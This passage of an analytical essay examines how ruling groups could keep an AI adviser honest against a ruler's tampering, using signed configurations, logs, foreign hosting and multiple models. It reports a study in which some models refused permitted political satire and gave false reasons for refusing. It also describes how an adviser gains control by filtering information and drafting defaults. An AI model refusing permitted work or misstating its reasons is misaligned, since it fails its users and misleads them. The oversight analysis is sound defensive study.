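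Politburo members could learn much without the leader, from the army, the KGB, the foreign ministry and regional party secretaries. They lost some of that independence under Leonid Brezhnev, whose ally Konstantin Chernenko ran the department that distributed the leadership's papers. In December 1979 Brezhnev and three colleagues decided among themselves to invade Afghanistan. Other Politburo members then signed a short handwritten resolution that referred to the country only as "A". They could still object, but by then they were mostly approving decisions based on information held by a smaller circle.

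Shared evidence of a leader's mistakes does not always unite elites against him. Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, had seen in the villages of Hunan that harvest reports were false. In July 1959, at a meeting in Lushan, he wrote Mao a private letter criticising the Great Leap Forward. Mao had the letter printed and handed to everyone there, and then denounced him. Many of those present knew that Peng was largely right, but each saw that nobody would defend him, and they joined in the attack. The famine went on to kill tens of millions.

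After Mao's death the Chinese Communist Party banned personality cults, and the constitution of 1982 limited the president to two consecutive terms. Retired elders remained powerful enough to bring down two party leaders, in 1987 and 1989. Under Hu Jintao, who led the party from 2002 to 2012, the Politburo Standing Committee had nine members, most of whom oversaw a particular field, such as the police, the economy or party discipline. Each member could draw on reports from his own officials. Senior leaders also received confidential bulletins from the state news agency, Xinhua, containing news that it left out of its public reports.

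Xi Jinping, who took over in 2012, has closed many of these routes. He chairs the commissions that now supervise the economy, security and foreign policy, and since 2017 Politburo members have had to send him a written report on their work each year. In 2018 the legislature abolished the presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to 2. The vote also helped Xi by making it common knowledge among the delegates that almost nobody would resist. Since 2022 his allies have filled the Standing Committee. Its members still run large organisations and must know a lot, but they owe their posts to him, and outsiders can't tell what they dare say to one another.

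Meng counts China among the dictatorships governed by rules, and it has had orderly successions. Egorov and Sonin, writing after Xi began his third term, observe that the government has gradually removed the restrictions on its top leader. Each description can be accurate for its period. The written limits of 1982 lasted while several people had the power to defend them, as Meng's theory would predict.

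### One adviser for the whole group

A ruling group that wants to protect its AI adviser should first make sure that every member receives the same forecast, in the same words, at the same time. A tamper-evident log lets each member check his copy against the recorded one, but he still doesn't know whether the others have seen the same forecast. Exchanging confirmations doesn't fully solve this problem. If the navy's commander confirms receipt to the police chief, he can't be sure that the confirmation arrived, and if the police chief replies, he can't be sure that his reply arrived either. It is simpler to open each meeting by showing the logged forecast on a screen that everyone can see.

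Chile's commanders lost the official results because they depended on the army's network. Each member of the coalition should therefore have a copy of the adviser on computers that his own people run. The office should also deliver forecasts on fixed dates, so that all the members notice at the same time if the ruler blocks one. This arrangement suits groups whose members already have their own staff and territory, such as the rulers of the UAE's seven emirates.

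Rival agencies could each run a different model. A ruler who wanted a comforting harvest forecast would then have to corrupt the models of the army, the finance ministry and the security service while officials who distrust one another watched. But the agencies would have their own motives. Suppose the true loss is 30 per cent of the harvest. The army reports 40 because it wants emergency powers, the agriculture ministry reports 15 to hide its failures, and the finance ministry, with nothing at stake, reports 30. Taking the middle figure gives the right answer here, but it would give a wrong one if two agencies skewed their forecasts in the same direction. The ruler could also quote whichever model suited him. The coalition should agree on how to combine the forecasts before it sees them, and give every agency the same basic data.

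### Three keys out of five

The group can also prevent any one person from changing the adviser's configuration. Engineers would program the adviser's computers to accept a new configuration only if it has a valid digital signature, and would split the signing key among five people so that any three of them together can sign.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7. Someone picks a curve that has a height of 7 at *x* = 0, such as

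*f*(*x*) = 7 + 2*x* + *x*²

and gives the five members its heights at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Three points are enough to work out a curve of this type, so any three members can recover the 7. Two points fit countless such curves, each with a different height at zero. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing at all, and newer methods let three members sign without ever putting the key together. A plainer version gives each member a complete key of his own and requires three signatures. For a cabinet that is probably better, because the log then shows who approved each change. The key that secures the top level of the internet's domain name system has a similar safeguard: at least three of seven trusted officers must take part before anyone can use it.

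The protection depends on who holds the keys. Suppose the ruler wants a dishonest change. Holders who are loyal to him always approve it, and each of the others gives in with a probability of 20 per cent, independently of the rest. The chance that the change goes through is then:

| Loyal holders | Three of five must approve | All five must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 18% | 0.2% |
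| 2 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 100% | 4% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

If the ruler appoints all five key holders, the mathematics is still sound but no longer protects anything. Beatriz Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that formal bodies such as courts and legislatures cannot easily restrain a dictator, because they answer to whoever appoints them. She suggests that a dictator can make his promises more credible by letting a party decide who gets positions of power. The equivalent for the keys is to have each service or faction choose its own holder, and to require three existing holders to approve any replacement. Chile's Constitutional Tribunal shows that appointees sometimes defy the people who chose them, but its judges had eight-year terms and knew that the regime was divided.

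Requiring all five members to approve, as the junta did for its laws, gives much better protection against a ruler with two or three loyalists, but it also lets any one member block an honest repair. If each member is available and willing to approve a necessary update 90 per cent of the time, the update passes 99 per cent of the time under the three-of-five rule and 59 per cent under unanimity. A group could require unanimity for changes to the system prompt and sources, but only three signatures for security repairs.

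Keys protect only the computers that check them. A ruler whose guards control the building can bring in another machine that doesn't check them, so each coalition member's own staff should receive the attestation reports.

### When the elite would rather not know

This assumes that the ruling group wants accurate advice, but sometimes it prefers a shared lie. In 1959 Alexei Larionov, the party boss of the Soviet region of Ryazan, promised to triple its deliveries of meat to the state within a year. Officials met the target by slaughtering breeding stock and buying animals from other regions, and Moscow honoured the region. Larionov killed himself in 1960 as the fraud came to light. The lie had suited nearly everyone with the power to expose it. In the wheat example, a minister whose districts sent false reports will not vote to protect the forecast that reveals them. Members who eat well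 whatever the harvest also have little reason to take risks to protect the forecast. Elites are likely to defend advice most strongly when it concerns threats to themselves, such as wars, bank failures and the ruler's attempts to gain power over them.

The group can also use the adviser against the ruler. Showing a forecast to everyone at once raises *p* for any joint action, including a coup against a ruler who has broken no rule. A forecast that his support is collapsing could cause the collapse, even if it was wrong. A faction with three keys could alter the adviser to make the ruler look incompetent, so he needs the log and the attestation as much as his colleagues do.

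These dangers give a ruler good reason to refuse. Sharing power makes his promises more believable but also gives his rivals better means to overthrow him, which the political scientist Jack Paine calls the threat-enhancing effect. In Paine's model, sharing power therefore does not always solve the problem it is meant to. A ruler might still agree if his colleagues are already strong and suspicious. Boix and Svolik argue that allies who can see the accounts have no need to rebel on mere suspicion, and a ruler may value that if he expects bad harvests that are not his fault.

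As a ruler's power becomes more personal, he needs his colleagues' trust less. He can then cut off their access to the AI adviser in small steps, each too minor to be worth a fight: first the exploratory questions, then the security forecasts, then the harvest forecasts. The group would do well to agree, while it is still strong, to treat any missed delivery as a serious breach. Once it is weak, its members can learn only what the ruler's offices send them, unless they have a source he doesn't control, as Chile's commanders had in the opposition's vote count.

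## Foreign-hosted models and international data standards

Some outsiders who want honest figures don't depend on the ruler for their jobs. Foreign lenders want to know whether he will repay them, international organisations can demand data under treaties, and a foreign company can run an AI model on computers that his engineers can't access. Any of them might enforce honest reporting in a country that has no enforcer of its own. The best evidence on whether they do comes from economic statistics, because every country that joins the International Monetary Fund (IMF) promises to report its figures accurately.

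### What the IMF can demand

Article VIII, Section 5 of the IMF's founding treaty lists the data that members must supply, including national income, prices and foreign reserves. A government that can't produce better figures does not break the rule. If it could but doesn't, the IMF's managing director reports it to the Executive Board, whose members represent governments. The board can declare a breach and set remedies with deadlines. If the government misses them, the board can issue a statement of concern and then a declaration of censure. Bretton Woods Project's *Fund censures Argentina over inflation figures* (2013) gives the next steps as a declaration of ineligibility, which bars the country from borrowing from the IMF, and the suspension of its voting rights. Finally, the board of governors can expel the country. Suspension needs 70 per cent of the votes and expulsion 85 per cent,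 so a country with powerful allies is fairly safe from both.

The IMF also runs voluntary standards for publishing data. The strictest of the original ones is the Special Data Dissemination Standard. The IMF created it in 1996, after investors in Mexico learned too late that the country's reserves were nearly gone. A subscriber publishes a set of statistics on a fixed schedule, announces the release dates in advance, discloses which officials see the figures early, and gives notice of major changes in method. The IMF checks whether the figures appear on time but does not vouch for their accuracy.

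A similar standard for AI advisers could require a government to disclose who may change the adviser's configuration, who reads each forecast before ministers do, and when the next forecast is due. Outsiders would then notice if a forecast was missing, but not if one that arrived on time was false.

### The censure of Argentina

Argentina subscribed to the standard in 1996 and remained a subscriber while it falsified its inflation rate. The IMF's board declared a breach in July 2011, issued a statement of concern in September 2012 and censured Argentina on 1 February 2013, according to the IMF (2016). The IMF had never censured a member before (Gulf News' *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data*), and by then the figures had been false for six years. Argentina's economy minister, Hernán Lorenzino, called the decision a "double standard" (Bangkok Post's *Argentina to launch new inflation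 data method*). The board gave the government until 29 September to solve the problem, and later set a series of new deadlines, the last at the end of February 2015, according to the IMF.

The IMF had little leverage over Argentina's government, which had repaid its IMF loans in 2006 and did not want another. The false figures were also saving the government money, because the payments on some of its bonds rose with official inflation. Reform came only with the new government elected in 2015, which stopped publishing the price index for several months while rebuilding it. In August 2016 the IMF's board noted the authorities' "extraordinary efforts" and offered to lift the censure in November if progress continued (IMF 2016). The board lifted it that November. The censure did not stop the falsification, but it gave the next government a list of corrections to make and a public reward for completing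 them.

Some foreign creditors had more leverage over Argentina. It had issued securities that paid out in years when its economy grew fast enough, and English law governed some of them. In 2023 a judge in London, without needing a vote by other governments, ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion. The judge found that it had wrongly withheld a payment for 2013 when it changed the way it calculated growth.

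A loan contract could protect an AI adviser in the same way. The interest rate might rise by half a percentage point if a named auditor abroad reported a configuration change that the government had not logged. On a debt of $10 billion, that would cost the government $50 million a year. The clause would work only for rulers who borrow under foreign law, and only if lenders asked for it. They probably would if they based their loans on the adviser's budget forecasts, but they would have no reason to if the adviser assessed threats from the army.

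### Greece and the statistician

The European Union has more power over its members' figures than the IMF does. Its statistics office, Eurostat, checks the deficits that governments report and publishes a reservation when it doubts the figures. It did so for Greece five times between 2004 and early 2010. In 2009 Greece sent Brussels a deficit forecast of 3.7 per cent of GDP. In October a new government raised the forecast to 12.5 per cent, and lenders began to lose confidence in the country.

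In 2010 Andreas Georgiou, a statistician from the IMF, became head of Greece's new statistics authority, ELSTAT, under international pressure. He put the 2009 deficit at 15.4 per cent, according to bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026). Eurostat accepted his figures without reservation. Greek prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into him in September 2011.

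Andreas Georgiou, a former president of ELSTAT, was charged with inflating the deficit to justify austerity. Judges cleared him for the third time in 2019 (Xafa (2025), *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*). He was also charged with breach of duty for not putting the corrected figures for 2006 to 2009 to a vote of ELSTAT's board. The ISI (2025), an international association of statisticians, says he was following the European Statistics Code of Practice, which makes the head of a statistics office solely responsible for its methods and results. A court acquitted him in 2016, but another convicted him in 2017 and gave him a two-year suspended sentence (Amstat News (2023)). A civil court also found him liable for "simple slander", an offence in Greek law that covers true statements if they damage someone's reputation. The Supreme Court annulled that decision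 in 2023 (Amstat News (2023), *Greek Government Withdraws Challenge, Removing Obstacle for Georgiou*).

Outsiders helped him, but slowly. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in March 2023 that his trial for breach of duty had been unfair, and the Greek Supreme Court agreed to reopen the case. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported on 14 September that the Supreme Court had annulled the conviction, 15 years after the investigation began. The European Commission vouched for the Greek data from 2010 to 2015 while the prosecutions were under way, but would not comment on court proceedings in a member state (Proto Thema). Xafa, an economist, thinks the prosecutions were meant to show that Greece's lenders had conspired to impose austerity on it. This is one commentator's interpretation, but it is consistent with the charges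 being revived after several acquittals.

European institutions therefore protected the number far better than the person who had produced it. Similarly, a ruler can prosecute a local engineer who refuses to change an AI model's prompt, and her case will discourage others from refusing. Anyone who relies on outside support for an adviser should make sure it covers the staff too, for example by promising them legal fees, a job abroad and a visa.

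Since 2011 the EU has been able to fine a euro country up to 0.2 per cent of GDP for misreporting its deficit or debt. It fined Spain €18.9 million in 2015 over the Valencia region's health spending, and Austria €29.8 million in 2018 over the accounts of Salzburg. Both governments paid, but they were already subject to European courts and had a great deal to lose by leaving the EU, and few rulers have accepted a similar arrangement.

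### What lenders pay for openness

A ruler might accept outside scrutiny if it made borrowing cheaper. John Cady, an IMF economist, estimated in 2005 that emerging economies paid spreads about 20 per cent lower on new foreign bonds after they subscribed to the Special Data Dissemination Standard. The spread is the extra interest a country pays compared with a very safe borrower, such as the US government. Rachel Glennerster and Yongseok Shin found in *Does Transparency Pay?* (2008) that spreads fell by 11 per cent after a wider set of transparency reforms. A fall of that size would save $44 million a year for a country that owes $10 billion and pays 4 percentage points more than the US government.

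Governments often start publishing more data while they are also improving their finances, and lenders may be rewarding the improvement. Glennerster and Shin tried to separate the two effects by using the IMF's schedule of country reviews, which partly determined when a government could publish more. Their lower estimate is therefore probably the safer one. Neither estimate shows that lenders reward accuracy, since a country can subscribe to a data standard and then publish false figures, as Argentina did. And $44 million a year won't deter a ruler from lying if he thinks an honest forecast could lose him power.

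### When the model runs in another country

A foreign host can protect the adviser without deciding to punish anyone. Suppose the country with the failing wheat crop rents its model from a company abroad. The ruler's engineers can't copy the weights or retrain them in secret. But the weights are only one part of the configuration, and most of the simpler tricks remain available:

| What the ruler tries | Does foreign hosting stop it? | What the contract could add |
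|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Yes, unless the host lets customers fine-tune it | No fine-tuning without notice to every minister |
| Add an instruction to the system prompt | No | The host signs each answer together with a hash of the full prompt |
| Filter or rewrite the answers | No | The host sends them directly to every minister |
| Supply false harvest reports | No | The host adds satellite images and prices that it collects itself |
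| Switch supplier | No | A notice period in which both models answer the same questions |

These terms would work automatically, which matters because a company has little reason to confront a paying customer over a wheat forecast. A minister who received the signed answer directly could compare it with the version from the ruler's office. But in most governments, the ruler's office would negotiate the terms. Unless the host supplied attestation, ministers would also have to trust it to run the model it describes.

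A foreign host that keeps its own log holds evidence that the ruler can't delete. But governments that fear leaks usually ask the host to promise to keep nothing. As a compromise, the host could store only hashes of its log entries.

The last row of the table is the hardest to enforce, because a ruler who dislikes his supplier can download a capable open-weight model and run it in his own country, where none of these terms apply.

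### How candid foreign models are about rulers

A model that runs abroad might still be reluctant to criticise the ruler it advises. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions and which Meta funds through a trust, tested something close to this in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Researchers put seven kinds of request to ten models from six companies, including Meta. The requests concerned five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, the researchers asked about four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and repeated each request five times, which produced 13,524 usable answers. All the requests were in English and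 came from Australia, where such criticism is legal, and most of the computers running the models were in the United States.

When the researchers asked for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14 per cent of the time for the permissive places and 34 per cent for the restrictive ones. The gap varied greatly between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
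|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Some refusals came with plainly false reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against Saudi Arabia's crown prince, saying it could not criticise any specific political leader, yet it wrote one against Donald Trump in all five attempts. The model also refused 47.5 per cent of the requests about Taiwan, a democracy, but only 7.5 per cent of those about the other four permissive places, so its refusals did not divide neatly between democracies and autocracies.

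A model that refuses to write a protest flyer might still advise a cabinet accurately, for example by forecasting a failed harvest. The question in the study closest to advising was whether a leader or government had done a good job. Among the models that answered, the share of favourable answers did not differ significantly between restrictive and permissive places. The models were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places, but 57 per cent of those answers mentioned risk, so many probably reflected concern for the user's safety. The results suggest that some foreign models will avoid openly criticising a ruler, but they are weak evidence that the models would misjudge his policies.

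Who trained a model seems to matter more than where it runs. The two DeepSeek models were developed by a Chinese company but ran mainly on American servers. When they gave an opinion on China's leaders and institutions, one was favourable 84 per cent of the time and the other 100 per cent. Moving a model to a neutral country would not remove a preference its developer had trained into it.

The Oversight Board could not determine what caused the differences, but it names bias in the training text, later fine-tuning and deliberate company policy as possible causes. The companies have since released newer models. The Board used few prompts and did not test other languages. In the study of state media described earlier, commercial models were more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English, so a ruler who asks in his own language may get less candid answers than these figures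 suggest.

### The price of depending on foreigners

A leader's questions to an AI adviser, such as "How long would our fuel last under a blockade?", can reveal a lot about his plans to whoever hosts the model. If the host is foreign, its government may be able to get them too. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order American companies to hand over data they control even if they store it abroad, and Chinese law obliges companies to help the country's intelligence services. A secure enclave, which uses hardware to isolate data during processing, would hide the questions from the host's staff, but few governments would trust it with their war plans.

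The host can also cut the adviser off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union sanctioned it, though neither India nor the United States had. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara went to court in Delhi. A government could lose its AI adviser in the same way during a war or famine. It could keep a spare copy of the model at home, but then the ruler's engineers would have the weights. It would be safer to leave the copy with a third country and agree beforehand on who may release it.

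The host's own government may also want to influence the advice. A slight bias towards buying American wheat or Chinese telephone equipment would be worth a lot to exporters and very hard for the customer to detect. Leaders who worry about this have a legitimate reason to want their own model, and many governments are paying for one. The UAE's plan for its agentic AI is part of this trend. But a ruler can more easily get access to the weights of a national model than to those of a model hosted abroad.

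Switzerland's publicly funded language model, Apertus, avoids part of this trade-off. Two Swiss universities and the national computing centre released it in September 2025 with its weights, training data and code. Anyone abroad can keep a copy, so if a government ran Apertus at home and secretly altered it, outsiders could reveal the change by comparing the two versions' answers. They would still need to know the system prompt and the data the government's version received.

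### How a government presses its supplier

A powerful customer may punish a company that resists it. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let it use the models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In response, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

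The Pentagon had a serious argument that an elected government, not a private company, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Although the dispute concerned what the military could do with the models, not what the models told anyone, it shows how much pressure a government can put on a supplier. The contract was worth up to $200 million, but the label threatened Anthropic's business with every company that also worked for the military. The government had a replacement the same day, and if it had demanded a more favorable economic forecast, another supplier might have been just as quick to offer one.

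Purchasing rules can apply the pressure less visibly. Under Trump's July 2025 executive order on "woke AI", models bought by US agencies must be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideology that developers must keep out, and it requires agencies to charge suppliers for removing a model that breaks the rules. Some of its provisions would help an auditor. A developer may not deliberately build a partisan judgement into the answers unless the user asks for it or can easily see it, and a company can show that it complies by disclosing its system prompt. But the government, as the customer, decides what counts as neutral. A company that isn't sure will tend to choose the answer the current administration would like. Since companies rarely train a separate model for one customer, foreign cabinets may receive the same answer.

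The host country's government can therefore influence a foreign adviser even if the leader who uses it can't. A leader on good terms with that government can exploit this by asking it to speak to the company on his behalf.

### Comparing models from several countries

A cabinet could avoid depending on any one supplier by putting each important question to several models. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025), an essay that reports no measurements, recommends this "ensemble governance" for critical decisions. If a cabinet rented models from an American, a French and a Chinese company, no single government could easily slant all three, and a hidden loyalty in one would show up as a disagreement with the others.

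Disagreement between models can help reveal unreliable advice. In the Oversight Board's test, DeepSeek-V3 gave favourable opinions in all 60 of its usable answers to questions about China, while Grok 4 Fast did so in 2 per cent. A minister who saw both sets of answers would know that at least one model was unreliable on the subject, but would not know which one.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose the harvest is equally likely to fail or to be adequate, and each of three models gives the wrong forecast 10 per cent of the time. If one model forecasts an adequate harvest, there is still a 10 per cent chance that it will fail. If all three do and their errors are independent, that chance falls to 0.14 per cent. Now suppose each model is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, but half of its errors come from a shared cause, such as the same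 misleading articles in the training text, that makes all three wrong together. When all three forecast an adequate harvest, the chance that it will fail is then 5.8 per cent, about forty times higher than with independent errors, so the second and third models add little.

Language models share errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when different companies had built them. This is probably because developers use similar designs and training methods, train on overlapping text that comes mostly from the internet, and in some cases train on the answers of other companies' models.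 Hosting the models in different countries does not remove these causes.

According to the Oversight Board's figures, Grok 4 Fast, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 gave favourable answers about Turkey's leaders and institutions in 0, 0 and 2 per cent of cases respectively. The agreement between two American models and a Chinese one may mean that Turkey's government was performing badly, or only that all three were trained on the same foreign press.

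Before a cabinet relies on two models to check each other, it can measure how often they make the same errors. It could give both models 200 old questions with known answers. If each gets 20 wrong and their errors are independent, they should both miss the same question about twice. If that happens 12 times, the cabinet should treat the pair as little better than one model. The questions should cover the country's own harvests and budgets, since models that make different errors on famous subjects may still share every error on obscure ones.

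Giving each model different evidence would help more than using different models. All three models will miss the failed harvest if they are given the same ten false district reports. If one receives only the district reports, another only satellite images and the third only grain traders' prices, their agreement is much stronger evidence, because one official's telephone calls can no longer falsify everything they receive. An office that can afford only one model could run it three times, once on each source.

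prue also points out that most leading models run on Nvidia's chips, so a single flaw or export ban could disable several at once. In the Cold War the Pentagon required at least two factories to be able to make its critical electronic parts. A cabinet could similarly insist that one of its models run on another manufacturer's hardware, which would keep some advice available in an emergency but would not make the models' errors any more independent.

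## When the protected adviser gains power of its own

A leader who can't change an AI adviser may not be able to correct it either. Voters can remove an elected leader, but not an adviser that nobody is allowed to alter. If ministers come to follow whatever it recommends, whoever or whatever shapes its recommendations will be governing without having been elected. This is the main democratic objection to insulating AI advisers from leaders.

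### How an adviser comes to govern

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that an AI adviser could gain power of its own without a coup or the AI rebelling. The paper distinguishes *auctoritas*, the formal right to decide, from *potestas*, the practical capacity to govern. In imperial China, emperors kept *auctoritas* while much of their *potestas* passed to the people who handled their papers.

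An adviser can gain power by choosing what information reaches the ruler. After the An Lushan rebellion of 755–763, Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military papers past the slow civil service. Over time the eunuchs began deciding which reports the emperor saw first. They could influence his decisions without forging anything, for example by delaying a famine report until he had approved a military campaign. An AI adviser does similar sorting when it searches government files. Typically, software turns the question and every document into lists of numbers and gives the model only the closest matches. If the model reads only the 20 documents closest to "wheat harvest", a report of a strike at the port where imported grain would land may rank 300th, and the leader won't hear about it.

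An adviser can also influence a decision by choosing which options to present. Suppose it tells the leader he can import one million tonnes of wheat, import two million, or ration bread. He can choose freely among these, but may never consider releasing the army's wheat reserves because that option isn't on the list.

Writing the default decision gives an adviser even more influence. The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 so that he could rule alone, which left more paperwork than one person could handle. Under his successors, secretaries attached a draft reply to each document. The emperor could write his own reply, but he usually approved the draft in red ink. A modern leader might do the same if a system like the UAE's for issuing Cabinet decisions drafted them for him. Suppose he receives 40 drafts a week, 2 per cent of them contain a serious error, and each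 error takes 50 hours to fix. If checking a draft takes three hours and saves only one on average (0.02 × 50), he will sign them all unchecked, including about 40 faulty ones a year. A more accurate adviser would give him even less reason to check, and somebody could slip in a few slanted drafts without his noticing.

Contradicting the adviser can also become too dangerous. In 207 BC, according to the historian Sima Qian, the Qin chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court, called it a horse, and later prosecuted the officials who had called it a deer. Sima Qian wrote about a century later, under the dynasty that replaced the Qin, so the story may be exaggerated.

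A leader who contradicts an AI adviser risks blame rather than prosecution. Suppose he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its forecast is wrong. If he overrules it and it proves right, he loses 10 units of support for ignoring the country's best forecaster. If he follows it and it proves wrong, he can share the blame and loses only 3. He loses an average of 4 units by overruling it (0.4 × 10) and 1.8 by following it (0.6 × 3), so he follows advice he thinks is probably wrong. Publishing forecasts and making leaders explain their disagreement help to protect honest advice, but they also make it politically riskier to overrule bad advice.

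A government may grow more dependent on its AI adviser over time. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) warns that AI can improve people's immediate performance while weakening their ability to do the same task alone. If an agriculture ministry relies on AI forecasts and stops training its own forecasters, in ten years it may have nobody who can tell the leader when the adviser is wrong.

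Finally, a trusted adviser gives some of its authority to whoever maintains it. Ming emperors often let eunuchs write the red-ink approvals for them, and in the 1620s one of these eunuchs, Wei Zhongxian, came to dominate the government. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe a workshop in which experts worked through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan with a hypothetical AI assistant. They conclude that the agency that builds and owns such a system could gain influence over other agencies, and that the best-funded ones, such as the Department of Defense, are the most likely to build it. The experts wanted to know how the AI had reached its recommendations, and weighed them against those of the people in the room, but one expert compared having it at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

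### What the cross-national test can show

Niu also looks for signs of this process in ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, using a public database of reported AI failures and a United Nations index of online government services that runs from 0 to 1. When a country's index rose by 0.1, the probability that the database recorded any AI failure there the next year fell by about 10 percentage points. But the index did not predict the number of recorded failures per inhabitant. Niu interprets the results to mean that digital administrations absorb problems before the public hears of them.

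Niu acknowledges that governments making fewer mistakes could produce the same pattern. The main estimate uses only 80 observations and is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A second version is significant but relies on six countries. The United Nations publishes its index only every two years, so the 80 observations are not fully independent. The database also includes failures by private companies, and the data don't measure whether a leader lost power to an adviser.

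The test therefore adds little to the historical argument. But two scandals show that serious harm can occur with little sign of it in the public record. In Australia and the Netherlands, both highly digital states, automated systems helped officials wrongly demand money from benefit recipients for years before the governments stopped it.

Niu chose the Chinese cases to illustrate the mechanism, so they can't show how often it operates. From the late seventeenth century, Qing emperors partly remedied the problem by letting selected officials send them sealed reports that bypassed the secretaries.

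### Tucker's conditions for unelected power

Critics of central bank independence make a similar objection. In *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia*, Morris (2025) points out that raising interest rates reduces inflation partly by putting people out of work, and that it also moves money from borrowers to banks. Voters can't remove the officials who make this choice, and politicians can use them to avoid blame. When a journalist asked about a rate rise in 2003, Australia's prime minister, John Howard, replied, "I'm not here to explain the Reserve Bank's decision." A leader could just as easily blame an AI adviser for an unpopular policy.

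Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, supports independent central banks but wants strict limits on such delegation. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, argues that expertise alone can't justify it, because an independent body could give public advice and leave the decision to a politician. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his seven conditions. They are much easier to meet for an adviser that only makes forecasts than for one whose recommendations usually become decisions:

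| Tucker's condition | Adviser that only forecasts | Adviser whose recommendations usually become decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers can specify the goal | Yes, accuracy | No, people disagree about what good policy is |
| Public preferences are stable and concern a major social cost | Yes for famines and bank failures | Only on some subjects |
| Politicians can't credibly commit themselves | Yes, they gain by suppressing awkward forecasts | On some subjects, such as inflation |
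| The tools should work, and outside experts can judge them | Yes for harvests, less so for rare disasters | Doubtful, because nobody sees how the rejected options would have turned out |
| No big choices about distribution, values or political power | Mostly, if others set the thresholds | No |
| The legislature can oversee the body and its rules | Only with technical staff and full access | The same, but results are harder to judge |
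| Public esteem can hold officials to the goal | For the staff, not the model | For the staff, not the model |

The last condition applies least well to AI advisers. In a 2020 article for the Cato Institute, Tucker explains that unelected officials will stick to their mandate if they value the respect of the public and their peers more than short-term popularity or their next job. There is no good reason to expect this of an AI model, so regular tests and published scores would have to keep it to its mandate instead.

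Tucker also thinks central bankers should not offer opinions, even in private, on matters they don't need for their mandate. A general-purpose chatbot will discuss almost anything, so to follow Tucker's rule, the office that runs the adviser would have to limit it to a list of subjects.

### Does the leader still decide?

Defenders of an insulated adviser can reply that a central bank sets interest rates, whereas an adviser leaves the decision to the leader. Morris similarly distinguishes the central bank from Australia's Human Rights Commission, which has equally vague goals but issues recommendations that nobody has to follow. The reply is persuasive only if leaders feel free to reject what an AI recommends.

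In most experiments, people partly follow AI advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension among eleven products. Each then saw either a risky or a cautious AI recommendation and could revise the choice. Eighty-one per cent did so, nearly all of them towards the recommendation, moving about halfway on average. Overall, the final portfolios reflected 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations. If the same share applied to grain, someone who secretly cut the recommended imports from two million tonnes to one million would reduce actual imports by 370,000 tonnes. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no detectable difference, so giving reasons may not make a leader more critical of advice.

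In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no discussion. They found the chatbot more convincing and trustworthy than the human adviser, but donations were about the same in all three groups. Advice may matter less when a choice depends mainly on a person's values.

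Training may also help people to judge advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the public did. They were also nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser had been extensively tested as when testing was still under way, a difference that hardly affected the public. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so training may not explain the whole difference between the groups. Too little deference can also be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship whose crew rejected correct output from their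 computer system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner.

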